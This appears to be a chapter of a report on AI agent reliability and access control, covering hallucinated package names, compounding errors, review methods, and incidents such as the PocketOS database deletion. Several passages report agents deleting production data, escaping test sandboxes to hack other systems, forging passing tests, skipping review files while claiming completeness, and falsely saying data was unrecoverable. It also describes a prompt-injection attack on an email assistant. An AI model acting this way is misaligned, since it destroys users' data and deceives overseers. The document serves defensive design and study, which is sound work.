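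An invented name can also spread without an attacker. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name "react-codeshift", a blend of two real packages, to a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. Other developers copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 code repositories. Eriksen, who works for a security company, registered the name himself with a harmless package. After the first day, it was downloaded one to four times a day over the five days he shows. He attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, though downloads by people typing the same command would be counted the same way. By July, researchers had shown that attackers could use invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

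### How errors accumulate

An automated process may take dozens of steps, each using the results of earlier ones. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error and no errors are caught, the chance that all N steps are correct is 0.99^N, or about 61% for 50 steps. The chance falls below half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

If a check catches 90% of errors and the process corrects every error it catches, the chance of an uncaught error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The chance of completing 50 steps without an uncaught error is then 0.999^50, or about 95%.

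These figures are based on the assumption that a mistake at one step has no effect on the next. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose steps were each labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, where agents worked in a terminal, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

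Hard tasks probably account for some of this, since they can produce several errors in a row without one causing the next. But Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of its earlier work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning. Based on manual analysis, it estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks.

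At the software-engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 9% of 50-step runs would contain none. If they clustered, about 21% would contain none, but the other runs would have more errors on average. This fits the view in *The Horizon Gap* (2026) that long runs tend to go either well or very badly, and that independent errors are a useful starting assumption rather than an established law.

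The check's misses may not be independent of each other either. A check that catches 90% of errors on average may always miss one kind. If a program misreads the same currency symbol on 50 invoices, the check may catch all 50 errors or none.

A late check can still help if the process can recover. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are sound after 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are sound. But the check needs to look at more than the end of the run, because the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software engineering and computer use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined.

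### Cascading failures between agents

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, covers errors that spread between agents in its eighth entry, Cascading Failures. It describes false signals moving through automated pipelines "with escalating impact".

At the insurance firm, a research agent might record the competitor's growth as 14.2%. A pricing agent might then cut premiums to win back customers, and a third might email the new prices to brokers. Each agent would treat the previous one's output as fact. Adversa AI, a security company, points out that agents exchange ordinary language, so one agent's bad output easily becomes another's input. A conventional program would often stop with an error if it received data in the wrong form.

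PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, another company's summary of the entry, recommends isolating agents from one another and putting circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. A circuit breaker is code that stops work from passing through when it detects a problem, so it depends on the problem giving a signal. Wang and colleagues cite a study that put faults into messages between agents in 29,000 runs, and 21% of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal.

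In the same study, agents arranged in sequence or in a hierarchy completed about 3% of tasks despite the faults. Agents in a flat arrangement completed 53%, because correct information could still reach them by another route. The insurance firm could add such a route by having the pricing agent read the annual report as well as the research agent's summary.

Agents may ignore correct information they receive. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and the sample excluded successful runs, in which agents may have used such evidence well.

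### Retrieval from trusted sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a trusted collection for relevant text and adds it to the model's input. This can prevent errors caused by missing or outdated knowledge. A language model would have been more likely to answer Moffatt's question correctly if its input had included the airline's bereavement policy.

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval with eight small open models and four programming languages. Retrieval reduced the share of invented packages in 18 of the 32 combinations. Larger models invent fewer names even without retrieval, so this result is weak evidence of how much it would help them.

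A tool can also become less useful while its error rate falls, since a model that recommends no packages can't invent any. Djire and colleagues therefore measured whether the recommended packages were both real and relevant to the task. On that combined test, the best average result came from the simpler change of making the model always choose its most probable next word or word fragment. Retrieval did better when prompts contained invented names, an attack that raised the error rate by up to 45 percentage points.

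Retrieval can't correct an error in the trusted collection. The search may also return the wrong page, or the model may misread the right one. The insurance firm's chatbot could still pick the growth in total revenue instead of premium income, even with the competitor's annual report in its input.

### Checking sources and package names

A program can catch invented court cases, papers or packages with little effort by looking them up in a register. Yin's audit of 111 million scientific references shows that such checks are possible on a very large scale. But a source can exist without supporting the claim. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a real page that contradicted its own reply, so checking that the page existed would not have caught the error.

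Package names have the same problem. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. The developer needs "tabula-py", but PyPI also has a package called "tabula", which formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) report that half of the names they flagged as hallucinations in their tests were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These names passed a lookup, so the researchers needed a second program to catch them by judging each package's name and registry details.

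A lookup also fails to catch an invented package name once an attacker has registered it. Before then, the installation simply fails, but afterward the name passes the check and the harmful code installs. A firm can avoid this by allowing only packages that someone has reviewed, though developers then have to wait whenever they need a new one.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading both, so a person or another model usually does it, and either can make mistakes. Even a perfect check would accept a false claim if a mistaken source supported it.

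### Schema and range checks

A schema defines the form that output must take. For the pricing program, it could require a company name, a year and a percentage. A range check limits the values, for example to growth between −30% and 60%. Ordinary code applies these rules the same way every time. It would reject a missing year, a sentence in place of a number, or 142% where the model dropped a decimal point.

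The code would accept either 14.2% or 11.8%, since both are well formed. Only the annual report shows which is correct. Narrower limits would catch more errors but would also reject real figures in an unusual year.

Comparing figures with one another can catch errors that fall within the limits. This would have helped with the Air Canada decision, which a person wrote. The two ticket prices it lists add up to C$1,640.36, but it gives the total as C$1,630.36. A similar error makes the reduced fares C$10 too high. Together, the errors cost Moffatt C$20 in damages.

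Models are also worse at detecting well-formed errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers made agents' tools fail. The agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

The program that runs a team of agents sometimes issues a final answer that no agent produced. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one such team and found that this had happened in 26 of them, after a content filter stopped the agent in charge. A schema check would accept such an answer if its format were correct. A better check would be for the program to confirm that the agents had finished before it issued an answer.

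### Tests for generated code

Generated code is easier to check than prose because a test can run it on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents' reasoning overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet the agents still solved 72% of these tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. The researchers attribute the difference to the failing tests and error messages that coding agents receive. That is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

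Tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for. If the same model writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose a model calculates growth by dividing the increase by the new year's income instead of the old year's. A test based on the same formula would pass. A person reviewing the test might also miss the error, since programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

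Some agents also cheat by writing a placeholder solution or forging a passing check. Rahman and colleagues found this mostly in open-ended tasks that had no automatic check to expose it. Tests are therefore stronger evidence when someone other than the agent writes them and the agent can't edit them.

### Review by a second model

A second model can review output that no schema or test covers, such as a reply to a customer. How much this helps depends on how many of the first model's errors the reviewer misses. Suppose the first model is wrong 5% of the time. If the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 1% of all outputs are wrong and get through. If it misses 80% because it tends to make the same errors, that rises to 4%.

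Models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Similar training data is one likely reason. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same wrong name from them. If so, a reviewing model from another company could approve any of the 104 package names that all five models invented.

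Using a different kind of reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and models built for making decisions grade work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one decision model had made confidently. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human graders whose marks were treated as correct.

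Two models can also give the same wrong answer because both were given the same wrong document. If both rely on an outdated fare policy, the second model is not a useful check on the first, even if it comes from another company and was trained entirely differently. The reviewer should get the current policy from its original source.

Review can still help when the reviewer is prone to the same errors. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names were real, and three of them recognised names they had invented with more than 75% accuracy. Judging a name is easier than producing one, so a model may reject a name that it would itself have recommended.

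Reviewing a long run is much harder. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best result was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. Newer models may do better, but size alone did not help. Scout, a small model the researchers trained on labelled runs, did better than much larger ones. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. This approach needs several complete attempts, so it is better suited to code that a developer can throw away than to emails that an agent has already sent.

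An AI reviewer may also skip part of its work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not mention the omission. A developer can catch this with ordinary code that records which files the reviewer opened and compares them with the list it was given.

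## How agents come to take actions nobody intended

A coding agent that skips half the files in a review produces a poor review, but if it can also change files, a mistake may destroy them. For that to happen, the model has to produce a request that nobody wanted, and the system around it has to carry the request out. In the case of the insurance firm's email assistant, the false statement that several hundred messages were duplicates triggered the damage, which was possible because the assistant had a delete function it didn't need for sorting.

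OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency treats hallucination and prompt injection as triggers of unintended actions, and only excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as root causes. Later incidents point to several more triggers, most of which involve no attacker.

### What triggers an unintended action

The most ordinary trigger is an ambiguous instruction. "Clear out the Hendry folder" could mean filing its contents or deleting them. A colleague would probably know that Hendry is still a client, or would ask. An agent can ask too, but if its developer has told it not to so that it can work unattended, it has to act on one reading. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* mentions a user who asked the coding tool Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, applications and the operating system. People often look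 for duplicates to remove them, so the model may have read the request that way. Crane describes the case in one sentence, which is too little to rule out a plain error.

Agents can take unintended actions even when a request leaves little room for misreading. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Claude a routine page-renumbering task. Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox keeps old versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Claude blamed "my own carelessness" in an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, but what triggered the deletion remains unclear.

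A false belief about the environment is easier to recognise. A model's only information about the system it works on is the text in its input. If that text is wrong or incomplete, the model may act on a guess. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 misidentified a developer's home directory, which holds all of a user's files, as a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The command would have been reasonable if the folder had been a temporary backup, which is harmless to delete.

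An agent can also act on a false belief that people gave it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Attacks that would have been part of the exercise in a simulation were therefore intrusions into real systems.

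An agent may also look for a workaround when something blocks it. Error messages rarely show whether the obstacle is a fault or a deliberate restriction. "Access denied" may mean that a password has expired and finding the new one is part of the agent's job, or that the agent isn't allowed access. An agent that treats every obstacle as a fault will keep looking for ways past deliberate restrictions too.

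TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports two examples from the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models, working on a cybersecurity challenge, used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found an internet connection that its testers had not meant to provide and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for answers. In both cases, the models pursued the goal they had been given in a way the testers did not want.

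An agent can lose an instruction during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the program that runs the agent shortens the session record when it grows too long, usually by replacing older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask me before deleting anything", the model no longer receives that instruction. Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. It had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program shortened the record, the instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails.

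An agent can violate an instruction that is still in its context, and a better summary, which would have helped Yue, would not prevent this. Crane describes a Cursor session from December 2025 in which the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

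Prompt injection is the only one of these triggers that needs an attacker. The injected text can come from a user, a web page, an email, a compromised tool or, as OWASP notes, another agent. The attacker intends the resulting action, but the user and the deployer don't.

### The three conditions that let an output do damage

OWASP illustrates all three root causes with a hypothetical email assistant meant only to summarise incoming mail. An attacker sends a message whose hidden instructions cause the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The functionality is excessive because the mail component can send as well as read. The permissions are excessive because the assistant's login to the mail service allows more than reading. The autonomy is excessive because messages go out without the user pressing "send".

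Removing any one of the three could have prevented the leak, but the fixes are not equally dependable. A component that can't send or a read-only login stops the attack even if nobody is paying attention. Requiring the user to press "send" works only if the user reads the draft and notices the problem.

**Excessive functionality** often comes from convenience. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer tries out an extension, switches to a better one and forgets to remove the first, so the agent can still call it. In another, an extension meant to run one particular shell command fails to block others. A shell is a text interface through which a program can run almost any command on a computer. Coding agents commonly have one because their work is so varied, and the list of tools a developer approved is then a poor guide to what the agent can do.

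**Excessive permissions** give an agent more access to the systems behind its tools than its task requires. For example, an agent that recommends a shop's products may have only one tool, a database query, but use a login that also lets it change prices or read customers' orders.

**Excessive autonomy** means that an action with serious consequences goes ahead without a separate check. OWASP gives the example of an app that writes social media posts for a user. If the app also publishes them without approval, any claim it invents appears publicly under the user's name. Publishing is the app's purpose, so it needs both the function and the permission to publish, and the developer can reduce only its autonomy.

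The insurance firm can say in advance that sorting mail doesn't require deleting it, but it would struggle to list every command a coding agent will need to repair a program.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, who founded PocketOS, published his account the next day. Abdelwahab replied a few days later for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of what happened.

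The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk in Railway's cloud.

To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, to delete the volume with a given identifier. The API checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

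The token the agent found was almost certainly for Railway, because the command that both Crane and Abdelwahab print goes to Railway's address. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes instead that it was a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

Crane and Railway also disagree about why a token for web addresses could delete a database. Crane writes that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers can choose a token that covers a whole account, one workspace, or one project and environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Railway also lets outside apps use a login with permissions that the user grants individually.

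The two descriptions differ less than they seem to. All three kinds of token restrict where a request can act, but Abdelwahab describes none that restricts what it can do there. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented this deletion, but one created for changing web addresses in production might still have been able to delete the production disk. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route "produced a token with more access than the work required".

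Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their systems by hand, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could undo the deletion. The older API route that the agent used had no such delay. A reply in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms this difference. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

The backups at first seemed to be lost too. Crane reports that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers arrived to collect cars. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in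 the dashboard, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, used the disaster backups on Sunday evening to restore the data within an hour.

A full recovery seems more likely than a partial one, but the sources disagree. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The Deep Dive says that a three-month gap remains, but Crane reported the same gap in his first post, before the recovery, and The Deep Dive may have repeated it from there.

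Crane afterwards asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also listed the rules it had broken. If this account is right, the case combines two triggers: the agent worked around an obstacle, and it acted on a false belief about what it was deleting.

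The reply is weak evidence of either. Futurism warns that Crane's account leans heavily on the AI's own diagnosis, which is not wholly reliable. Like other model explanations, the diagnosis can be plausible without being faithful. The command and the token are much firmer evidence because Railway confirms both.

One of the broken rules also shows the limits of written instructions. In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. A person would see that the rule's purpose covers a database too, and the agent's reply applied it that way afterwards. But a list of forbidden commands includes only those its writer thought of beforehand, and a model may follow either the wording of a rule or its purpose.

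All three of OWASP's conditions were present. The agent could send any request over the internet, the token covered the whole account, and the deletion went ahead with no separate check. The excessive permission was unusual because nobody had given the agent the token. In practice, an agent's permissions include every password and token it can find. Crane had limited the task to staging, but the agent could read files that contained a token that gave access to production.

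### Two other database cases

In July 2026, a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework a website's comparison pages. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it read the code, run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) retells the story in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* from the developer's Reddit post, so it rests on one person's account.

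The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. It ran "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a structure. For the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and then rebuilds by replaying the recorded history of changes. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated history.

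The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and likes, along with nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated history did not include them. Within minutes, the agent reported that it had to stop and check for damage, then admitted that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site. It was a personal project, so the loss did little harm to anyone else.

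Headlines described this as an AI that confused a live system with a test one. It is also consistent with the record that the agent had the right address but misunderstood what Prisma does with a shadow database, which would be a narrower mistake. A clear label on the production database would help with the first mistake but not the second. The command's name would also have made the danger hard to spot, because "diff" normally refers to a comparison that changes nothing.

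An earlier case, from July 2025, helped make this kind of accident widely known. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding platform Replit's agent. The agent deleted his production database despite a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes, as *Cursor AI Deletes PocketOS Production Database in 9 Seconds* notes in passing. Lemkin reported that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

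The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent still had access to the production database, so nothing outside the model would have blocked the command. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, which suggests that the company did not want to rely on better instructions alone.

### How often agents overstep

Like the incident databases, these cases can't show how often agents overstep. The best available figures come from the companies that make the models.

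After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in production, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%.

The 48% comes from a test made up of tasks that invite overstepping, so it is not a rate for everyday use. Suppose the insurance firm gives an agent 2,000 tasks a month, and 20 of them block the agent as badly as OpenAI's tasks do. At 48%, the firm should expect about ten oversteps a month. Whether any of them causes damage would depend on what the agent can access.

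The newer model may still overstep sometimes, despite its 0% result. If a model oversteps in none of 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 1,000 trials the limit falls to about 0.3%. At 3%, the firm would see about seven oversteps a year. OpenAI also modelled the test on an incident it had already studied, and a developer is likely to have worked hardest on that kind of failure. Even so, the fall from 48% to zero is large enough to show that models can differ greatly in how they respond to the same obstacle.

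The comparison covers only one kind of unintended action, going beyond a target. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and found it significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access, and more robust to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, includes separate tests of whether the model respects warnings and an automatic reviewer. Another test plants a forbidden opportunity in a difficult hacking problem to see whether the model takes it. The card also forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This forecast should be closer to the rate in ordinary work, because it uses tasks that people really gave an agent.

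Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to act outside its boundaries. This finding comes from an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and it acknowledges that the tests still have limits. In June, it had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions. Because the Opus 5.5 result is relative, it helps someone choose between two models but doesn't let the insurance firm estimate how many oversteps to expect.

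Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so customers using the finished product should see fewer failures.

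Anthropic has also searched its records for past oversteps. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. Software picked out those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

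The search is better evidence that serious intrusions were rare in Anthropic's own testing than of any rate elsewhere. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that rate means little because the model probably had no outside system to break into in most of them. The search counted only serious cases, so it doesn't measure how often a model exceeded its limits in minor ways. The reviewer was itself a Claude model and may have shared the first model's errors.

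Even a low rate of mistakes can cause regular accidents when an agent does many tasks. If one task in 10,000 led to a destructive mistake, a company that ran 200 tasks a day would have one about every 50 days. A person who used the agent for five tasks a day might go five years without seeing one, and could honestly report that the agent was safe.

### Whether to blame the model or the access

People who have written about PocketOS agree that the agent made a bad decision and had too much access, but they disagree about which problem is more important to fix.

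Abdelwahab puts more of the blame on the agent. Railway's API had always carried out any authenticated request, and deployment scripts had relied on that, but the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing an unrelated problem. He argues that agents are poor at judging how much damage an action could do, and that they tend to keep going after a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help. In the July case, however, the agent stopped and reported the damage within minutes.

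Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. He had paid for the most capable model and given it explicit safety rules, but it deleted the database anyway. He concludes that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that the systems that receive an agent's requests have to enforce the limits. Antipov similarly attributes the July accident to both Claude's error and the way the developer had set up access. But a participant in the Railway forum thread wrote that people would be fine if they didn't leave such a key "in a random file like this guy did".

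Each of them has interests to protect. Railway sells hosting and recommends its own agent tools as the safer route. Crane had stored the token and was accountable to customers. The model companies have a commercial reason to present oversteps as problems their next model will fix. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement on the case from Cursor or Anthropic.

The main cases can be set side by side.

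| Case | Mistake in the agent's output | Access that let it do damage |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume to get past a credential mismatch | Token for the whole account; immediate deletion |
| July 2026 database | Gave the production database as the disposable one | Direct connection to production; no approval step |
| Replit | Made a change during a freeze | Live access to production |
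| Anthropic's hacking tests | Broke into real systems during a supposed simulation | Internet connection that should have been closed |

Every row contains both a mistake and enough access for the mistake to cause harm, partly because of how cases become public. Nobody writes about an agent that tries to delete a database and is refused, or one that has far too much access but never misuses it. A collection of accidents will therefore always seem to show that both causes were necessary, and it can't show which one contributes more.

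To find out whether a model's judgement or its access matters more, researchers would have to change one and hold the other constant. OpenAI's scope test comes close to doing this by changing the model, and the difference between 48% and 0% suggests that judgement matters a great deal when an agent is blocked. However, OpenAI did not state whether Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards, which makes the comparison less clear. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the same model does the same tasks with broad and with narrow access. Access clearly mattered in some accidents, since no model could have deleted PocketOS's volume with a token that Railway's API refused to accept for deletions.

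A deployment script sends only the requests its author wrote, so a token with too many permissions may sit in a file for years without doing harm. An agent, however, may send any request the token allows. Crane's Railway token already had too many permissions before he used an agent, but this began to matter only when something could use them in ways he hadn't planned. Access that has been safe for a company's scripts may therefore be unsafe for an agent.

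Agents can also extend their own access, which limits the argument from access. The agent at PocketOS found a token that nobody had given it, and OpenAI's models left their test environment through a vulnerability that nobody knew about. TechTarget also reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. A developer who has carefully limited an agent's permissions therefore still depends, to some degree, on the model not trying to get around them.

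## Restricting what an agent is able to do

The insurance firm can't change the model inside its email assistant, but it can choose which tools the assistant has, which login those tools use and which requests the mail server accepts. These limits apply whatever the model writes.

### The email assistant, one change at a time

In OWASP's example of a mail summariser, a crafted email makes the assistant forward sensitive messages to an attacker. OWASP's entry on excessive agency proposes three changes, each of which removes one root cause.

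| Change | Root cause removed | What happens to the forwarding request | How the risk could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mail component that can only read | Excessive functionality | The assistant has no send tool to call | Someone adds another tool that can send |
| A read-only login to the mail service | Excessive permissions | The mail service refuses it | The assistant finds or receives a wider login |
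| The user must press "send" on every draft | Excessive autonomy | It waits as a draft | The user presses "send" without reading |

A summariser never has to send anything, so the firm can make the first two changes and skip the third. Making both is worthwhile because each still prevents sending if the other fails. If an update adds a send function to the component, the mail service still blocks sending because the login doesn't permit it. If an administrator later widens the login's permissions because another program shares it, the component still has no send function.

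The firm also has to review the assistant's other tools. An assistant that can fetch any web page can send data out by including it in the address it requests, and one that can run shell commands can do almost anything. OWASP advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where they can. For example, an application that needs to save its output should have a tool that writes one file rather than a shell.

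OWASP's AI Exchange uses the same example and adds that the assistant should be able to read only the mail its user can read. It also lists misinformation in the summaries among the harms that read-only access helps avoid. This is too optimistic, because a crafted email can make a summary false even if the assistant cannot send email.

The assistant that sorts the manager's mail is harder to restrict because it has to change the mailbox. If the mail service has a single permission for both moving and deleting messages, a narrower login won't help. The firm then needs code between the assistant and the mail server that forwards requests to move messages and blocks requests to delete them.

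### One tool call from proposal to result

Suppose the firm writes this policy for sorting the manager's three thousand messages:

- The assistant may list, read and move messages, and may do nothing else.
- It may do this only in the mailbox of the person who started the task.
- It may not move messages with the label "legal hold".
- Its permission ends when the task finishes, or after two hours.
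- It may move at most 3,000 messages in a session.

The model now asks to move message 1,204 to a folder called "Duplicates". In a full design, the request goes through five steps.

1. The program that runs the agent passes the request to an enforcement point, which is code on the only route to the mail server. This code rejects any request that doesn't fit the tool's schema.
2. The enforcement point collects the facts for a decision: who started the task, what the task is, which labels the message has and how many messages the assistant has already moved. It takes them from the firm's own systems, because the model could be wrong about any of them.
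3. A policy engine, a separate program, compares the request and the facts with the written policy. It returns a decision, and the agent never sees the rules.
4. If the engine allows the request, the enforcement point attaches a credential for this operation and forwards it. The mail server makes its own check that the manager may move the message.
5. If the engine refuses, nothing reaches the mail server and the model receives the refusal as text. The enforcement point records the attempt in both cases.

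The AI Exchange recommends keeping both the policy engine, which decides whether to allow a request, and the enforcement point, which applies that decision, outside the agent. It also recommends that the enforcement point refuse requests while the policy engine is not responding.

A request to delete message 1,204 would have failed at the third step because the policy doesn't list deletion. However, the engine would have allowed the move even if the message was a signed contract and not a duplicate, because the policy doesn't define a duplicate. In that case, the manager's contract would have been misfiled but not deleted.

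Complete mediation is the decades-old security rule that a system should check every access at the moment of use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that agents make this rule harder to satisfy. One party asks for the task, a model chooses the action, a program holds the login and a service carries out the request. A service that checks only the login may do something for one user that only another user is entitled to, which is known as the confused deputy problem. For example, if a clerk asks a shared assistant for the chief executive's pay letter, and the assistant's login can open it, the clerk gets the letter.

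Surapani and colleagues also argue that a decision on a request should draw on a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the text behind the request came from. A request to forward a file looks the same whether it came from the manager or from a stranger's email, so checking the request alone can't distinguish the two.

### The user's rights, for as long as the task lasts

The usual remedy for the confused deputy problem is to run each action with the rights of the person the agent is serving. The clerk's request for the pay letter then fails, because the clerk isn't allowed to open it. The AI Exchange adds that the recipient's rights matter too. If the chief executive asks the assistant to send the clerk a summary of the letter, the system should check what the clerk is allowed to see.

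The user's rights are often far wider than the task requires. The manager may delete any message in the mailbox, so the mail server would have allowed an assistant with all of the manager's rights to delete the contracts. The AI Exchange therefore treats the user's rights as an upper limit on the agent's rights and recommends restricting the agent further to suit the task.

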